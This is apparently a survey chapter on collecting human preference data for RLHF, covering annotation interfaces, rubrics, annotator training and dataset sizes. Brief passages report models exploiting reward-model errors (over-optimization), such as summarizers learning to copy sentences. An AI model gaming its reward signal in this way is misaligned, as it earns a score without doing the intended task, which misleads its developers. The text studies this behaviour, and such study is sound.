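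In early experiments, pairs made from ratings were comparatively poor for training Bradley-Terry reward models. However, a reward model trained to predict the helpfulness ratings directly scored 93.0 on RewardBench, compared with 92.7 for the best model trained only on preference pairs. A builder who already has ratings may therefore do better to train on them directly than to convert them into pairs.

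### Rankings turned into pairs

A ranking contains a choice for every possible pair of responses in it. With k responses, the number of pairs is k × (k − 1) / 2, because each response can be paired with k − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. That is why InstructGPT's rankings of four to nine responses each yielded between 6 pairs (4 × 3 / 2) and 36 (9 × 8 / 2). If an annotator ranks four responses A, C, B, D from best to worst, the pairs are:

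- A preferred to C, B and D
- C preferred to B and D
- B preferred to D

Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts. These would make about 198,000 pairs if every ranking had four responses and nearly 1.2 million if every ranking had nine, so counting prompts and counting pairs give very different sizes for the same dataset.

An annotator who ranks nine responses reads nine texts, while labeling the 36 possible pairs separately would mean reading 72, most of them repeats. But nine texts are hard to remember and compare, and one mistake affects many pairs. If the annotator overlooks the merits of the best response and ranks it last, 8 of the 36 labels are wrong. A ranking also can't show circular preferences, because the annotator has to drop one of the circular judgments to produce an order.

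### Choosing replies in a live conversation

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), annotators talked to the model. The interface showed two possible replies to each message they typed, and they picked one before writing the next message. They could also add notes and rate the conversation as a whole.

According to Lambert, a conversation in this kind of interface normally continues from the chosen reply, so each choice affects which comparisons come next. In Anthropic's helpfulness task, annotators asked for help with tasks such as writing or planning and picked the better reply each time, so the conversations tended to improve. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply, so the conversations got worse. Developers who want a harmless model have to treat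 the picked reply in this task as the rejected response.

Bai and colleagues chose this setup to explore bad behavior thoroughly, but admitted it was probably not ideal for teaching good behavior. The harmlessness data contain many comparisons between replies in conversations that have already gone wrong, and fewer from conversations where the model behaved well throughout. They believed this difference between the two halves of the data caused subtle problems in RLHF.

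A live conversation with six exchanges produces six preference pairs, but they share much of their text. Developers can treat each exchange as a separate prompt, though Lambert warns that they must be careful not to bias the training data. Repeated labels are also harder to collect, because every annotator has a different conversation. NVIDIA avoided this problem by fixing the conversation in advance and asking only about the last reply, so several people could judge the same pair.

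The interface can affect judgments in ways that nobody has studied well. Lambert's example is that users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it replies too fast. Response speed may therefore affect annotators in a live chat, but not those who read two finished responses.

### What annotators write

Annotators often write a good deal, although training needs only their choices. In Anthropic's interface, they wrote the human side of every conversation. OpenAI's annotators wrote prompts for the first InstructGPT models because customers did not yet send many instructions to the older models. NVIDIA's guidelines ask annotators for a total of 110 to 550 words per pair to explain the two helpfulness ratings and justify the choice.

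Researchers can use the annotators' written justifications to study the reasons behind the labels. About half of the justifications in HelpSteer3-Preference contain words related to correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing", and about a third contain words related to length or detail. In the science part, 62% contain correctness words. These counts are rough, and people can only write down the reasons they are aware of. An annotator who likes a response because it looks impressive may sincerely write that it is more complete.

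Written explanations can also reveal disagreement behind matching labels. In another record that NVIDIA shows, the user asks for a program that scrambles a sentence by reversing the words, reversing the letters in each word, and inserting each word's first letter between its other letters. Three annotators preferred Response 1, with labels of −1, −3 and −2. Their choice was reasonable because Response 2 left out the last step. But the feedback on Response 1 is contradictory:

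- One annotator wrote that it used the wrong first letter, taking it from the reversed word instead of the original.
- Another called the code fully correct and said that the prompt was ambiguous on this point.
- A third wrote that it did not reverse the words or enforce the 20-word limit, although the code does both.

The labels alone give no hint that one of the three had misread the program.

A second use of the human justifications is to train models that explain their choices. In the first attempt, Wang and colleagues used these justifications as examples to train a model to write its own before naming the better response. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while a model trained only to name the better response scored 90.0. The dataset had fewer than 7,000 pairs, and the researchers thought more data or more structured explanations might change the result.

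For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues had a model write its own analysis and rewarded it when its ratings and its ranking came close to the annotators' numbers. The best such models beat the best ordinary reward models by about 1.8 points on one benchmark and 1.4 on another, but used more than 100 times as much computation per judgment. Written analysis can evidently help a model judge responses even if people don't write the examples.

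The longer explanations have been more useful. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used them to train a feedback model that criticizes a draft answer so that another model can revise it. According to NVIDIA, these two models and a third that selects among the results raised a 70-billion-parameter model's score on Arena Hard from 84.9 to 92.7. This gain is a good reason to pay for written explanations, but it comes from using them as a separate kind of training data, not from better preference labels.

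Wang and colleagues report how much annotators wrote but not how long the work took, so the times here are rough estimates. An average pair in HelpSteer3-Preference has about 6,000 characters of conversation and responses, or roughly 1,000 words, which takes four minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The average justification has 215 characters, or about 36 words, which takes a little under two minutes to write at 20 words a minute. With three annotators on each of the 40,476 pairs, writing the justifications alone would take about 3,600 hours.

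At the same speed, the ratings' explanations, at 100 to 500 words, take 5 to 25 minutes to write, which is longer than reading the pair takes. The short justification takes much less time, and NVIDIA later limited it to one or two sentences. Justifications in HelpSteer2-Preference, which had no such limit, averaged 483 characters, and the researchers discarded 7.6% of them for never stating which response was better. The later guidelines also specify how to begin the first sentence.

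### Order, model names and who wrote the prompt

Annotators may favor whichever response they read first or last, so builders should randomize the order. Randomizing it for each pair keeps this bias from benefiting any particular model, but the bias still produces wrong labels when the responses are close in quality. Randomizing it for each annotator as well tends to cancel out the bias within a pair.

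In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of pairs and Response 1 in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues could not say whether annotators favored the later response or stronger models had appeared second more often. Properly randomizing the order of responses would have ruled out the second explanation. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the average label was almost exactly 0, which suggests that annotators did not favor either position. It doesn't prove this, because stronger models could have appeared more often in one position and hidden a bias toward the other.

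Hiding the models' names prevents annotators from choosing by reputation. NVIDIA's guidelines refer to the responses only by number. The text of a response can still reveal which company made the model, but annotators skip questions about the assistant's identity, which removes the most obvious cases.

An AI system's opinion can influence annotators as well. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, collected expert ratings and pairwise rankings to calibrate the AI judges behind a search assistant on RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. One group of experts saw only the query and the answer. Another also saw the AI judge's reasoning and the evidence it cited, which made subtle factual errors easier to find but might have led them to trust the AI too much. Senior experts settled cases where the groups' scores differed. This costs more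 than hiding the reasoning from everyone, but it shows where the extra information changes judgments.

Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the responses, and credits the question to John Schulman, one of the InstructGPT researchers. Prompt writers may reward responses that flatter them or agree with what they already believe. Using a different judge reduces that risk but makes live conversations impractical, because the next message depends on which response is chosen.

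The person who judges a pair of responses is sometimes the person who wrote the prompt. Anthropic's annotators judged replies to their own messages, and ChatGPT users do the same when the app shows them two answers. NVIDIA's annotators judged responses to other people's prompts, as did OpenAI's for most of the InstructGPT data, since those prompts came mainly from customers. An annotator who didn't write the prompt has less reason to want flattery but has to guess what the user meant. In the scrambling example, the annotators disagreed about which first letter the program should insert, a question the prompt's writer could have answered.

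## Builders' documents: rubrics and annotator training

A rubric can settle some questions in advance, such as whether a wrong number is worse than a missing step. Some rubrics now run to several pages. Early ones were a few lines long, and an experiment at OpenAI showed how much they left undecided.

### Annotators who rewarded copying

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Annotators saw four summaries of each text and picked the best. The rubric for Reddit posts consisted almost entirely of two descriptions: a good summary is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own, and a bad summary includes information that is not in the text.

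After training on 60,000 labels, the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. A majority of three annotators preferred the model's summary to the human-written one for 96% of posts and 84% of articles. A majority also preferred a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the text to the human-written summary for 97% of posts and 89% of articles.

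Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations for the copying. The first is that copied sentences are usually true. When the researchers checked 30 of the model's summaries for each source, 26 were accurate for Reddit and 29 for news. A second model, trained on human-written summaries before the preference training, copied far less, but only 11 of its 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of its 30 news summaries were accurate. The second explanation is that the researchers had told annotators to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy, but not copying.

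Annotators preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people, and accuracy alone does not explain why. The researchers suspected that annotators were taking a shortcut by checking mainly for copying, which is quick. The agreement rates fit that suspicion. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, two annotators agreed 46% of the time and two researchers 61%, but an annotator and a researcher agreed only 38% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. The annotators seem to have shared a standard that the researchers did not, although the samples were small enough that chance could explain part of the gap.

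Quality checks were unlikely to catch this. Scale AI, which managed the annotators, first trained a small trusted group, then tested everyone else on items where several of the trusted annotators agreed. Such a test identifies workers who differ from the trusted group, so if that group also liked copying, the test would have reinforced the habit. However, Scale AI sometimes compared labels with a small number from the researchers.

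An accident in the same project showed how directly one line of a rubric can affect a model. In a separate task, annotators chose the most cheerful continuation of a story, under instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. A coding mistake reversed the reward, and the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

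### Teaching annotators the researchers' standard

Stiennon and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, tried to prevent a repeat. In the earlier project, the model had kept changing while annotators worked, which left little time to check labels. The new team sent out large batches of comparisons instead and worked much more closely with the people labeling them:

1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves, hired a few annotators to do the same, and discussed the disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group.
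2. New annotators did paid practice on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept people who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough.
3. Before reading the original post, annotators wrote down what they took each summary to mean. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story might miss.
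4. Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could find disagreements and show them to the annotators.
5. The researchers sometimes labeled comparisons again themselves. They also answered questions in a chat room, held office hours, and dismissed the weakest performers.

They also checked whether annotators' standards drifted by including comparisons between the same baseline model's summaries and the human summaries in most batches. A change in how often annotators preferred one side would probably have meant that their standards had shifted, but the rate stayed roughly constant.

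The rubric listed six qualities in rough order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. Placing essence above accuracy may help explain why most annotators in the wedding-dress example chose the less accurate summary. The instructions gave no firm rules for such conflicts, which annotators were expected to learn to handle through practice and feedback. Another team using the published rubric could therefore get different labels.

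Some evidence suggests that the closer supervision worked. Simple copying did poorly with the new annotators on Reddit posts, where it had won 97% of its comparisons before. But Stiennon and colleagues had also kept only posts whose human summaries were a certain length, so copying may have been compared with better summaries. One human summary in the 2019 paper reads, in full, "Emma music gud yes very love magic". On news articles, the carefully trained annotators still preferred the first three sentences to the human summaries, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked. Some of the 2019 labels that looked like mistakes may therefore have been correct, because the human summaries were bad.

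In a later OpenAI project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), annotators often gave one another detailed feedback on finished tasks, and the annotator who had done the task could respond. The project's rubric also made "essence" more concrete. Everything in a summary should be important, and nothing left out should be more important than what is included.

### What rubrics tell annotators to do

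A rubric for a general chatbot has to cover far more than summaries. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues defined three criteria and illustrated each with examples:

- **Helpful** responses follow the user's intention. They answer the question the user meant to ask, avoid rambling, and do not assume that "football" means American football.
- **Truthful** responses do not invent facts or mislead. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the response should correct the premise, and a vague "it's not totally clear" is not good enough.
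- **Harmless** responses do not cause physical, psychological or social harm, or damage property or the environment. Bad real-world advice counts as harm.

The published rubric says that truthfulness and harmlessness usually matter more than helpfulness. Annotators should make an exception only when one response is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine, law or loan applications. If two responses are about equally helpful but go wrong in different ways, the one more likely to harm the user ranks lower. In borderline cases, annotators should ask which response they would rather get from a customer assistant.

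However, annotators used these rules only for the final evaluations. For the InstructGPT models' training data, Ouyang and colleagues told annotators to put helpfulness first instead. Putting safety first would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and they worried that it might also learn to refuse harmless ones.

DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow using 23 short rules, so that annotators wouldn't have to weigh everything at once (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). Each rule was written so that an annotator could understand it without reading the others. One forbids financial advice but allows general questions about investment. Others forbid Sparrow from threatening anyone, pretending to have a body, claiming to have feelings, or repeating itself unnecessarily. The researchers based the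 rules about harm on published research, and a lawyer helped with those on legal, medical and financial advice.

Annotators did two jobs. In one, they picked the best of several replies. In the other, they saw a single rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then said whether they had succeeded. The researchers trained separate reward models on the two kinds of judgment and added their scores together. In writing the formula, the researchers decided how much a pleasant answer should count against a broken rule, so annotators never had to. The formula averages the scores for all the rules, so a single violation has only a fraction of the weight it would have on its own.

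Glaese and colleagues tested whether specific rules worked better than one general rule against harmful statements. People trying to break a specific rule succeeded more often than people given the general rule and a list of examples, especially with financial advice, which few people thought to try. Annotators also agreed more often about violations of the specific rules. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that did not, a model trained to detect violations of each rule separately would rank the pair correctly 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a model trained only to detect whether a conversation was safe.

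At least 19 of 566 conversations aimed at the general rule contained kinds of harm that none of the specific rules covered. A general rule is therefore useful for finding gaps in the specific rules, even if it is a poor basis for most of the labels.

The guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference are longer and more precise. Wang and colleagues define every grade on each of the five rating scales and tell annotators how to turn the ratings into a preference. Annotators compare the responses first on overall helpfulness, then on correctness, clarity, length and, last, complexity of language. Overall helpfulness already takes the other four into account, so correctness is the first separate quality they consider. Length and complexity matter only if the responses are tied on the other three ratings.

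The guidelines also ask annotators to consider how much damage mistakes do, not just how many there are. In one example, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 soccer tournament. A response that names Spain but gets the date and city wrong is better than one that names England with the right date and city, because the user mainly wanted to know the winner.

For code, Wang and colleagues added questions about whether the program has enough comments to be readable and whether it follows established coding styles. For prompts in languages other than English, annotators penalize a response in the wrong language according to how much it inconveniences the user. An English answer to a Chinese prompt loses two points for clarity, but a Japanese answer loses four, because Wang and colleagues assume that users can read English.

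These additions may have changed what annotators noticed. In the code part of the dataset, 38% of the written justifications mention length or detail, versus 31% in the general part. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the instruction about comments. That is plausible, but code differs from prose in many ways, and nobody labeled the same programs without the instruction.

### One pair under three rubrics

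Suppose a user asks, "My grandmother's bread recipe says 200 °C, but my oven only shows Fahrenheit. What should I set it to?" Two invented responses follow.

- **Response 1:** I love homemade bread, and a family recipe makes it even better! Set the oven to 350 °F and let it heat up fully before the bread goes in.
- **Response 2:** 200 °C is 392 °F, so set it to 390 °F or 400 °F.

Response 1 is friendlier and includes a useful tip, but 350 °F is only about 177 °C. An annotator who followed NVIDIA's guidelines might give these ratings:

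| Scale, from 1 to 5 | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness and completeness | 2 | 5 |
| Coherence and clarity | 5 | 5 |
| Complexity of language | 1 | 1 |
| Length | 3 | 2 |
| Overall helpfulness | 2 | 5 |

The helpfulness ratings differ by three points, so the label is "Response 2 is much better". The guidelines also call for that label whenever one response is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake. None of the scales measures warmth, so warmth could affect the label only through the overall rating.

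Response 2 also wins under the InstructGPT evaluation rules. It is more truthful, and Response 1 does not qualify for the exception because a wrong temperature is not much more helpful. Response 2 should also win under the priorities used for training, since Response 1 doesn't solve the user's problem. But even with a very detailed rubric, an annotator who didn't check the conversion might well choose Response 1 because it is warm and practical and Response 2 is curt.

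Sparrow's rules would penalize "I love homemade bread" for claiming feelings or preferences, but they might not penalize the temperature error. One rule requires statements that could plausibly be true, and 350 °F is an ordinary baking temperature. In that case, annotators would have to catch the error when they choose the better reply.

A smaller mistake shows where NVIDIA's guidelines are less exact. Suppose Response 1 gave the right temperature but added that Anders Celsius was Danish, when he was Swedish. An annotator might then rate Response 1 a 4 for helpfulness and Response 2 a 5, as before. The guidelines allow "slightly better" for a difference of up to one point and "better" for a difference of one or two, so either label would be correct. With the scaled loss, "better" counts twice as much in training as "slightly better". A two-point difference similarly allows either "better"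 or "much better".

### Choosing and preparing annotators

Rubrics work only if annotators understand them and have the knowledge to apply them. Ouyang and colleagues selected their annotators with four tests:

1. Candidates marked which prompts and responses contained sensitive material, such as toxic, sexual or political content. The researchers compared the answers with their own.
2. Candidates ranked several responses to real prompts, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
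3. Candidates wrote answers to sensitive prompts that required tact, and the researchers graded them from 1 to 7.
4. Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted a team with a wide range of backgrounds but could not legally hire by demographic group.

The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on the first two tests and an average grade of 6 on the third. They treated these as soft limits and made the final choice subjectively.

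DeepMind relied more on training its annotators. Glaese and colleagues recruited native English speakers in the UK with at least an undergraduate degree. Each person practiced on 5 to 10 tasks written by the researchers, and saw the right answer and an explanation after each one. For rating rules and choosing replies, the researchers also wrote questions that anyone who understood the task should get right, and used data only from people who answered at least 75% of them correctly.

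An annotator can understand a rubric and still not know whether a proof is valid, so Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for science prompts, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for other languages. They point out that the AI companies with the strongest models were still hiring human specialists to label data, and take this as a sign that expert labels remained valuable. This evidence is indirect, since companies can pay for things that turn out not to help.

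Direct evidence on screening is scarce. Stiennon and colleagues left out the labels of annotators who agreed with others less often, and their reward model did not improve. They had already dismissed the weakest annotators, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen without any screening. It does suggest that once a team has removed careless workers, the loss of labels from stricter selection may outweigh the gain in quality.

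### A protocol from 2026

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) publish an unusually complete set of rules for annotators in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. They collected preferences between two long, AI-written research reports for each of more than 5,000 questions. They then used these preferences to train a model that writes reward rubrics, the checklists that an AI judge applies during training.

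The 16 annotators all had at least a master's degree and had shown in an interview that they could read long analytical texts critically in Chinese and English. Each then judged 20 practice pairs for which the researchers had agreed on the right answers after long discussion. Before starting work, a candidate had to match at least 16 of those answers and discuss the results with the lead annotator.

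Twenty pairs are enough to exclude people who guess, but not to measure anyone precisely. If each pair is an independent trial with the same chance of agreement, the binomial formula gives these results:

| Candidate's long-run agreement with the researchers | Chance of matching at least 16 of 20 |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.6% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 96% |

More than a third of candidates whose true score is exactly 80% would fail even though they deserve to pass, and about a quarter of those whose true score is 70% would pass. The interview and the discussion may correct some of these errors.

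During the real work, annotators first wrote down what the question required. They read both reports in full without comparing them, and then reread them side by side on four dimensions:

- **Alignment:** whether the report answers the question in the requested scope and format
- **Usefulness:** whether it contains concrete, verifiable information
- **Completeness:** whether it covers the important parts of the subject
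- **Coherence:** whether it is well organized and free of contradictions

Annotators then chose the better report overall and wrote a short reason. Lv and colleagues gave the dimensions no fixed weights because they wanted the data to show how people trade one against another. But when the dimensions conflicted, annotators were to apply them in the order listed. This makes the labels more predictable, but the data then partly reflect the researchers' own priorities in these conflicts, which are the most informative cases.

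The instructions warn annotators not to be swayed by length, elaborate formatting or the number of citations. The researchers expected each pair to take 10 to 15 minutes and flagged any that took less than 3. Nobody could label more than 30 pairs a day. At least three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Under the guidelines, a pair without a majority goes to a fourth annotator. Three people who must choose between two reports always produce a majority, so this rule presumably applies when the team has thrown out a vote.

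To check that standards held up, the team mixed gold items into each batch, at 5% of the pairs. Annotators who scored below 80% on them over a window of 50 items had to stop and retrain. If the window is 50 gold items, an annotator would have to label 1,000 pairs to fill it. With 5,000 questions, three votes each and 16 annotators, the average annotator would label only about 940 pairs, so the check would come too late for most of them. If the window is 50 pairs of any kind, it would contain only two or three gold items, and one mistake could trigger retraining. The gold items also came from the practice set, so annotators may have recognized them.

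Other checks were probably more useful. The lead annotator reviewed a random 2% of finished pairs and every pair annotators had marked as low confidence. The team also reviewed whole batches with low agreement.

### Letting annotators interpret the words

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did almost the opposite in 2022. They did not aim to define "helpful" and "harmless", and for the most part "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit" (quoted in Coyne, 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*). They chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, not for agreement with the researchers or with each other, and banned only a few whose work was very poor.

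Anthropic's researchers hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as good value for money as a smaller one with more checking. The policy also avoids a problem with detailed rubrics. If researchers overlook a kind of harm when writing a rubric, annotators who follow it closely may ignore that harm even when they see it.

The disadvantage of letting annotators decide what "helpful" means is that each label then depends more on criteria the dataset doesn't record. One annotator might call a blunt medical answer helpful because it is clear, and another might call it unhelpful because it is unkind.

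Wang and colleagues describe the resulting dataset as low quality, and it came last of four datasets in a comparison by Pukdee and colleagues. But its responses also came from weak, early models, and its prompts were fairly simple, so these results are poor evidence against letting annotators interpret the criteria. A fair test would give the same pairs to two groups of annotators, one with a detailed rubric and one without, and compare the models trained on each group's labels.

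### Whose judgment a label records

The disagreement is partly about what annotators are for. Coyne, who works at the University of Toronto, distinguishes three answers.

Under **extension**, annotators judge responses for the developers, who don't have time to judge them all. A good annotator chooses what the developers would have chosen, and the developers can overrule any label they dislike.

Under **evidence**, annotators know something the developers don't, so developers who ignore them risk being wrong. Annotators may know whether a drug dose is correct, or they may be a sample of the public whose answers show what most people find offensive.

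Under **authority**, annotators have a right to decide. Coyne compares them to a small legislature that represents the wider population. Their decision counts because of who they are, even if no correct answer exists.

Each answer leads to different choices about hiring and checking:

| Role of annotators | Whom to hire | How to check the labels | What to do with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developers do | Gold items written by the developers; agreement between annotators | Usually treat it as noise |
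| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement between annotators | Usually take the majority view |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the public's views well | Neither gold items nor agreement is suitable | Record how many people took each view |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither gold items nor agreement is suitable | Settle it by a fair procedure, such as majority vote |

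Coyne places the OpenAI projects under extension. Ouyang and colleagues state that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. Anthropic's policy fits evidence because it relied on the varied judgment of many people. Coyne puts Sparrow under evidence too, since whether a reply breaks a rule sounds like a factual question. That classification is less convincing because DeepMind's researchers chose the rules, wrote the correct answers for the tutorial and discarded data from people who failed their checks, all of which look like extension. The two categories can be compatible if the researchers want an accurate answer about whether the rule was broken.

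Developers who want to know what the public thinks but hire only people who agree with them will mostly learn what they already believed. The DeepResearch protocol has a mild form of this problem. Lv and colleagues say that their practice round was not meant to impose a single taste, but they admitted only people who matched their own choices at least 80% of the time. This test excluded careless readers, but if the practice pairs were close calls, it also excluded careful readers with different priorities. The long discussion behind the gold labels suggests that at least some of the pairs were close.

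Vague instructions can also cause a dataset to mix several kinds of judgment. An annotator who must decide whether a response is "harmless" may not know whether to apply the company's policy, their own view or the standards of their community, and different annotators may choose differently. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why annotators often disagree, but does not test the idea.

The proposed remedy is to collect separate labels for separate questions. In the oven example, the right temperature is a matter of fact, so developers should defer to annotators who know it or can look it up. Whether a chatbot should sound excited about bread is a matter of style, which Coyne thinks developers may reasonably decide themselves. For offensive language, annotators should report community standards. On politically divisive questions, such as when a chatbot should refuse to take a side,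 a representative group should have real authority.

Separate labels would make it clearer what each judgment means, but they require more annotation and more complicated training, and developers would still have to combine them. Coyne acknowledges that someone has to decide how to weigh warmth against accuracy, and that there are the same three options for who decides. In the rubrics described here, the developers decided, either by ranking the criteria for annotators or, in Sparrow's case, by writing the formula that added up the scores.

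## Dataset sizes, schedules and costs

Long rubrics, specialist annotators and repeated checks make each label more expensive, so a dataset builder who uses them must collect fewer labels or spend more. Published datasets range from fewer than 10,000 pairs to more than a million.

### What the published numbers count

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest dataset in the table below, 1.4 million comparisons that Meta used to train its chatbot. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), also from Meta, introduces Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries, and compares it with PRISM, an earlier dataset about differences in values. The counts for MultiPref, which has labels from both experts and crowdworkers, come from *ResponseRank* (2025). The 2026 entry is Arena Webdev Preferences, released with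 *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026). Arena users asked two unnamed models to build a website and voted for the one they preferred.

| Dataset | Year | Pairs | Labels per pair | Annotators | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summaries | 2020 | 64,832 | Mostly 1 | Trained contractors | Yes |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 198,000 to 1.2 million, from about 33,000 rankings | Mostly 1 | Screened contractors | No |
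| HH-RLHF | 2022 | About 162,000 | 1 | Crowdworkers | Yes |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 1,418,091 | Not stated | Vendors' annotators | No |
| PRISM | 2024 | 27,172 | 1 | 1,500 participants | Yes |
| MultiPref | 2024 | 10,461 | 4 | Two experts and two crowdworkers per pair | Yes |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 2024 | 9,125 | 3 to 5 | Vendor's annotators | Yes |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | 40,476 | 3 to 5 | Vendors' annotators, with specialists for science, code and languages | Yes |
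| Community Alignment | 2025 | 233,319 choices among four responses | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | 3,603 paid annotators | Yes |
| Arena Webdev Preferences | 2026 | 6,858 | 1 | Users of the site | Yes |

These figures count different things. MultiPref has 5,323 prompts, 10,461 pairs and 41,844 labels, and a paper could give any of the three as the dataset's size. HelpSteer3-Preference has one pair per prompt but at least 121,428 labels.

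Each "comparison" in Community Alignment is an annotator's choice of the best of four responses at one turn of a conversation. The median annotator made 67 comparisons in 26 conversations of two to four turns, or about one comparison per turn. Pairing each chosen response with the three rejected ones would produce almost 700,000 pairs.

Papers sometimes report different sizes for the same dataset. Stiennon and colleagues count 64,832 comparisons in OpenAI's summary dataset, while Touvron and colleagues list 176,625, probably because the larger number includes the evaluation data that OpenAI released at the same time. The HH-RLHF batches that Bai and colleagues describe add up to 162,000 comparisons, while the two Meta papers give about 166,000 and 169,000. Anthropic's crowdworkers made more judgments than any of these HH-RLHF figures, because the researchers left out every comparison that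 received the weakest preference grade.

The number of pairs in a dataset is also a poor guide to how many people's judgments it contains. Early in Anthropic's project, about 20 crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of the data, and Zhang and colleagues count 115 annotators in total. Community Alignment is less than 1.5 times as large as Anthropic's dataset but has about 30 times as many annotators.

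### Is 50,000 to 500,000 typical?

Three of the ten datasets in the table are clearly inside the range: OpenAI's summaries, HH-RLHF and, by its reported count, Community Alignment. Llama 2's is far above it. InstructGPT's could be inside or above it, depending on the average number of responses per ranking. The other five are below it, as is the set of preferences between research reports that Lv and colleagues collected in 2026 for just over 5,000 questions.

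HelpSteer3-Preference would fall within the range if we counted labels instead of pairs, but MultiPref and HelpSteer2-Preference still would not. The range is about right for large, general-purpose collections with one label per pair, but too high for most of the recent public datasets in the table, which are smaller and often have several labels per pair.

A large dataset can also contain few human judgments. Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, built about 100,000 pairs of stories to train a reward model for fiction. In about 6,000 pairs, the chosen story was the one with more readers on a literary website. In another 30,000, the chosen story was written by a human and the rejected one was an AI rewrite with deliberate flaws. In about 10,000 more, two models continued the same story, and the researchers assumed that the model with access to the human author's continuation had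 done better. A language model chose the winner in most of the rest. The researchers checked the assumptions behind the rewrite and continuation pairs on 20 examples each.

Public datasets are also an unrepresentative sample. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the default terms of vendors' contracts often prohibit buyers from releasing what they make with the data, and that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. A large company can collect preference data quickly. Llama 2's total passed 50,000 pairs with the third weekly batch and 500,000 with the ninth.

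### How much more pairs help

Stiennon and colleagues measured how much extra labels help by training reward models of seven sizes on between 8,000 and 64,000 of their summary comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy on unseen comparisons by about 1.1%, so eight times as many labels raised it by a little over 3%. Doubling the size of the reward model raised accuracy by about 1.8%. With all the data, their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model approached the accuracy of a single human annotator.

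Llama 2's reward models were still improving after more than a million pairs. Chatbot conversations are far more varied than summaries of Reddit posts, so a reward model plausibly needs more examples of them. However, Touvron and colleagues added the data in the order they collected it and tested on 1,000 pairs held out from every batch. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from later batches resembling the later test pairs, rather than from the amount of data.

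Their final helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 63.2% of the helpfulness test pairs. Agreement was 80.7% on pairs where annotators called one response "significantly better", but 54.7% where they called it "negligibly better" or were unsure. Average accuracy can therefore be low because many pairs are close, and more training data may not help much with those pairs.

A larger dataset provides more than accuracy on test pairs. A language model trained too hard against a reward model learns to exploit the reward model's errors, as OpenAI's summarization models did. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how this problem, called over-optimization, depends on the amount of data in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used an existing reward model to label 100,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of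 them.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the smaller reward models all did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but repeating the same data four times did not. Above 2,000, more comparisons produced better responses and less over-optimization. The judge in this experiment was perfectly consistent, so a project with human annotators might need more than 2,000 comparisons before its reward models do much better than chance.

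A more recent experiment in the same style covers most of the 50,000 to 500,000 range. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, first proved a limit on how much a model can gain from M comparisons, in a simplified setting where the quality of responses follows a bell curve:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread in quality between responses, K is how far training may move the model from its starting point, and p is the chance that a given response is a possible answer to a given prompt. The formula resembles the one for the best of many random draws, where each further improvement takes far more draws. For example, the tallest of 1,000 people is usually only slightly taller than the tallest of 100. The minimum means that extra training stops helping once data is the bottleneck, and vice versa. A developer with few comparisons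 should therefore keep the model close to its starting point.

They then tested the formula with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For each dataset size, they trained a smaller reward model and used it to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses. The improvement closely followed the square root of the logarithm of M. On a curve of that shape:

| Comparisons | Share of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 |
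|---|---|
| 10,000 | 49% |
| 50,000 | 74% |
| 100,000 | 85% |
| 300,000 | 100% |

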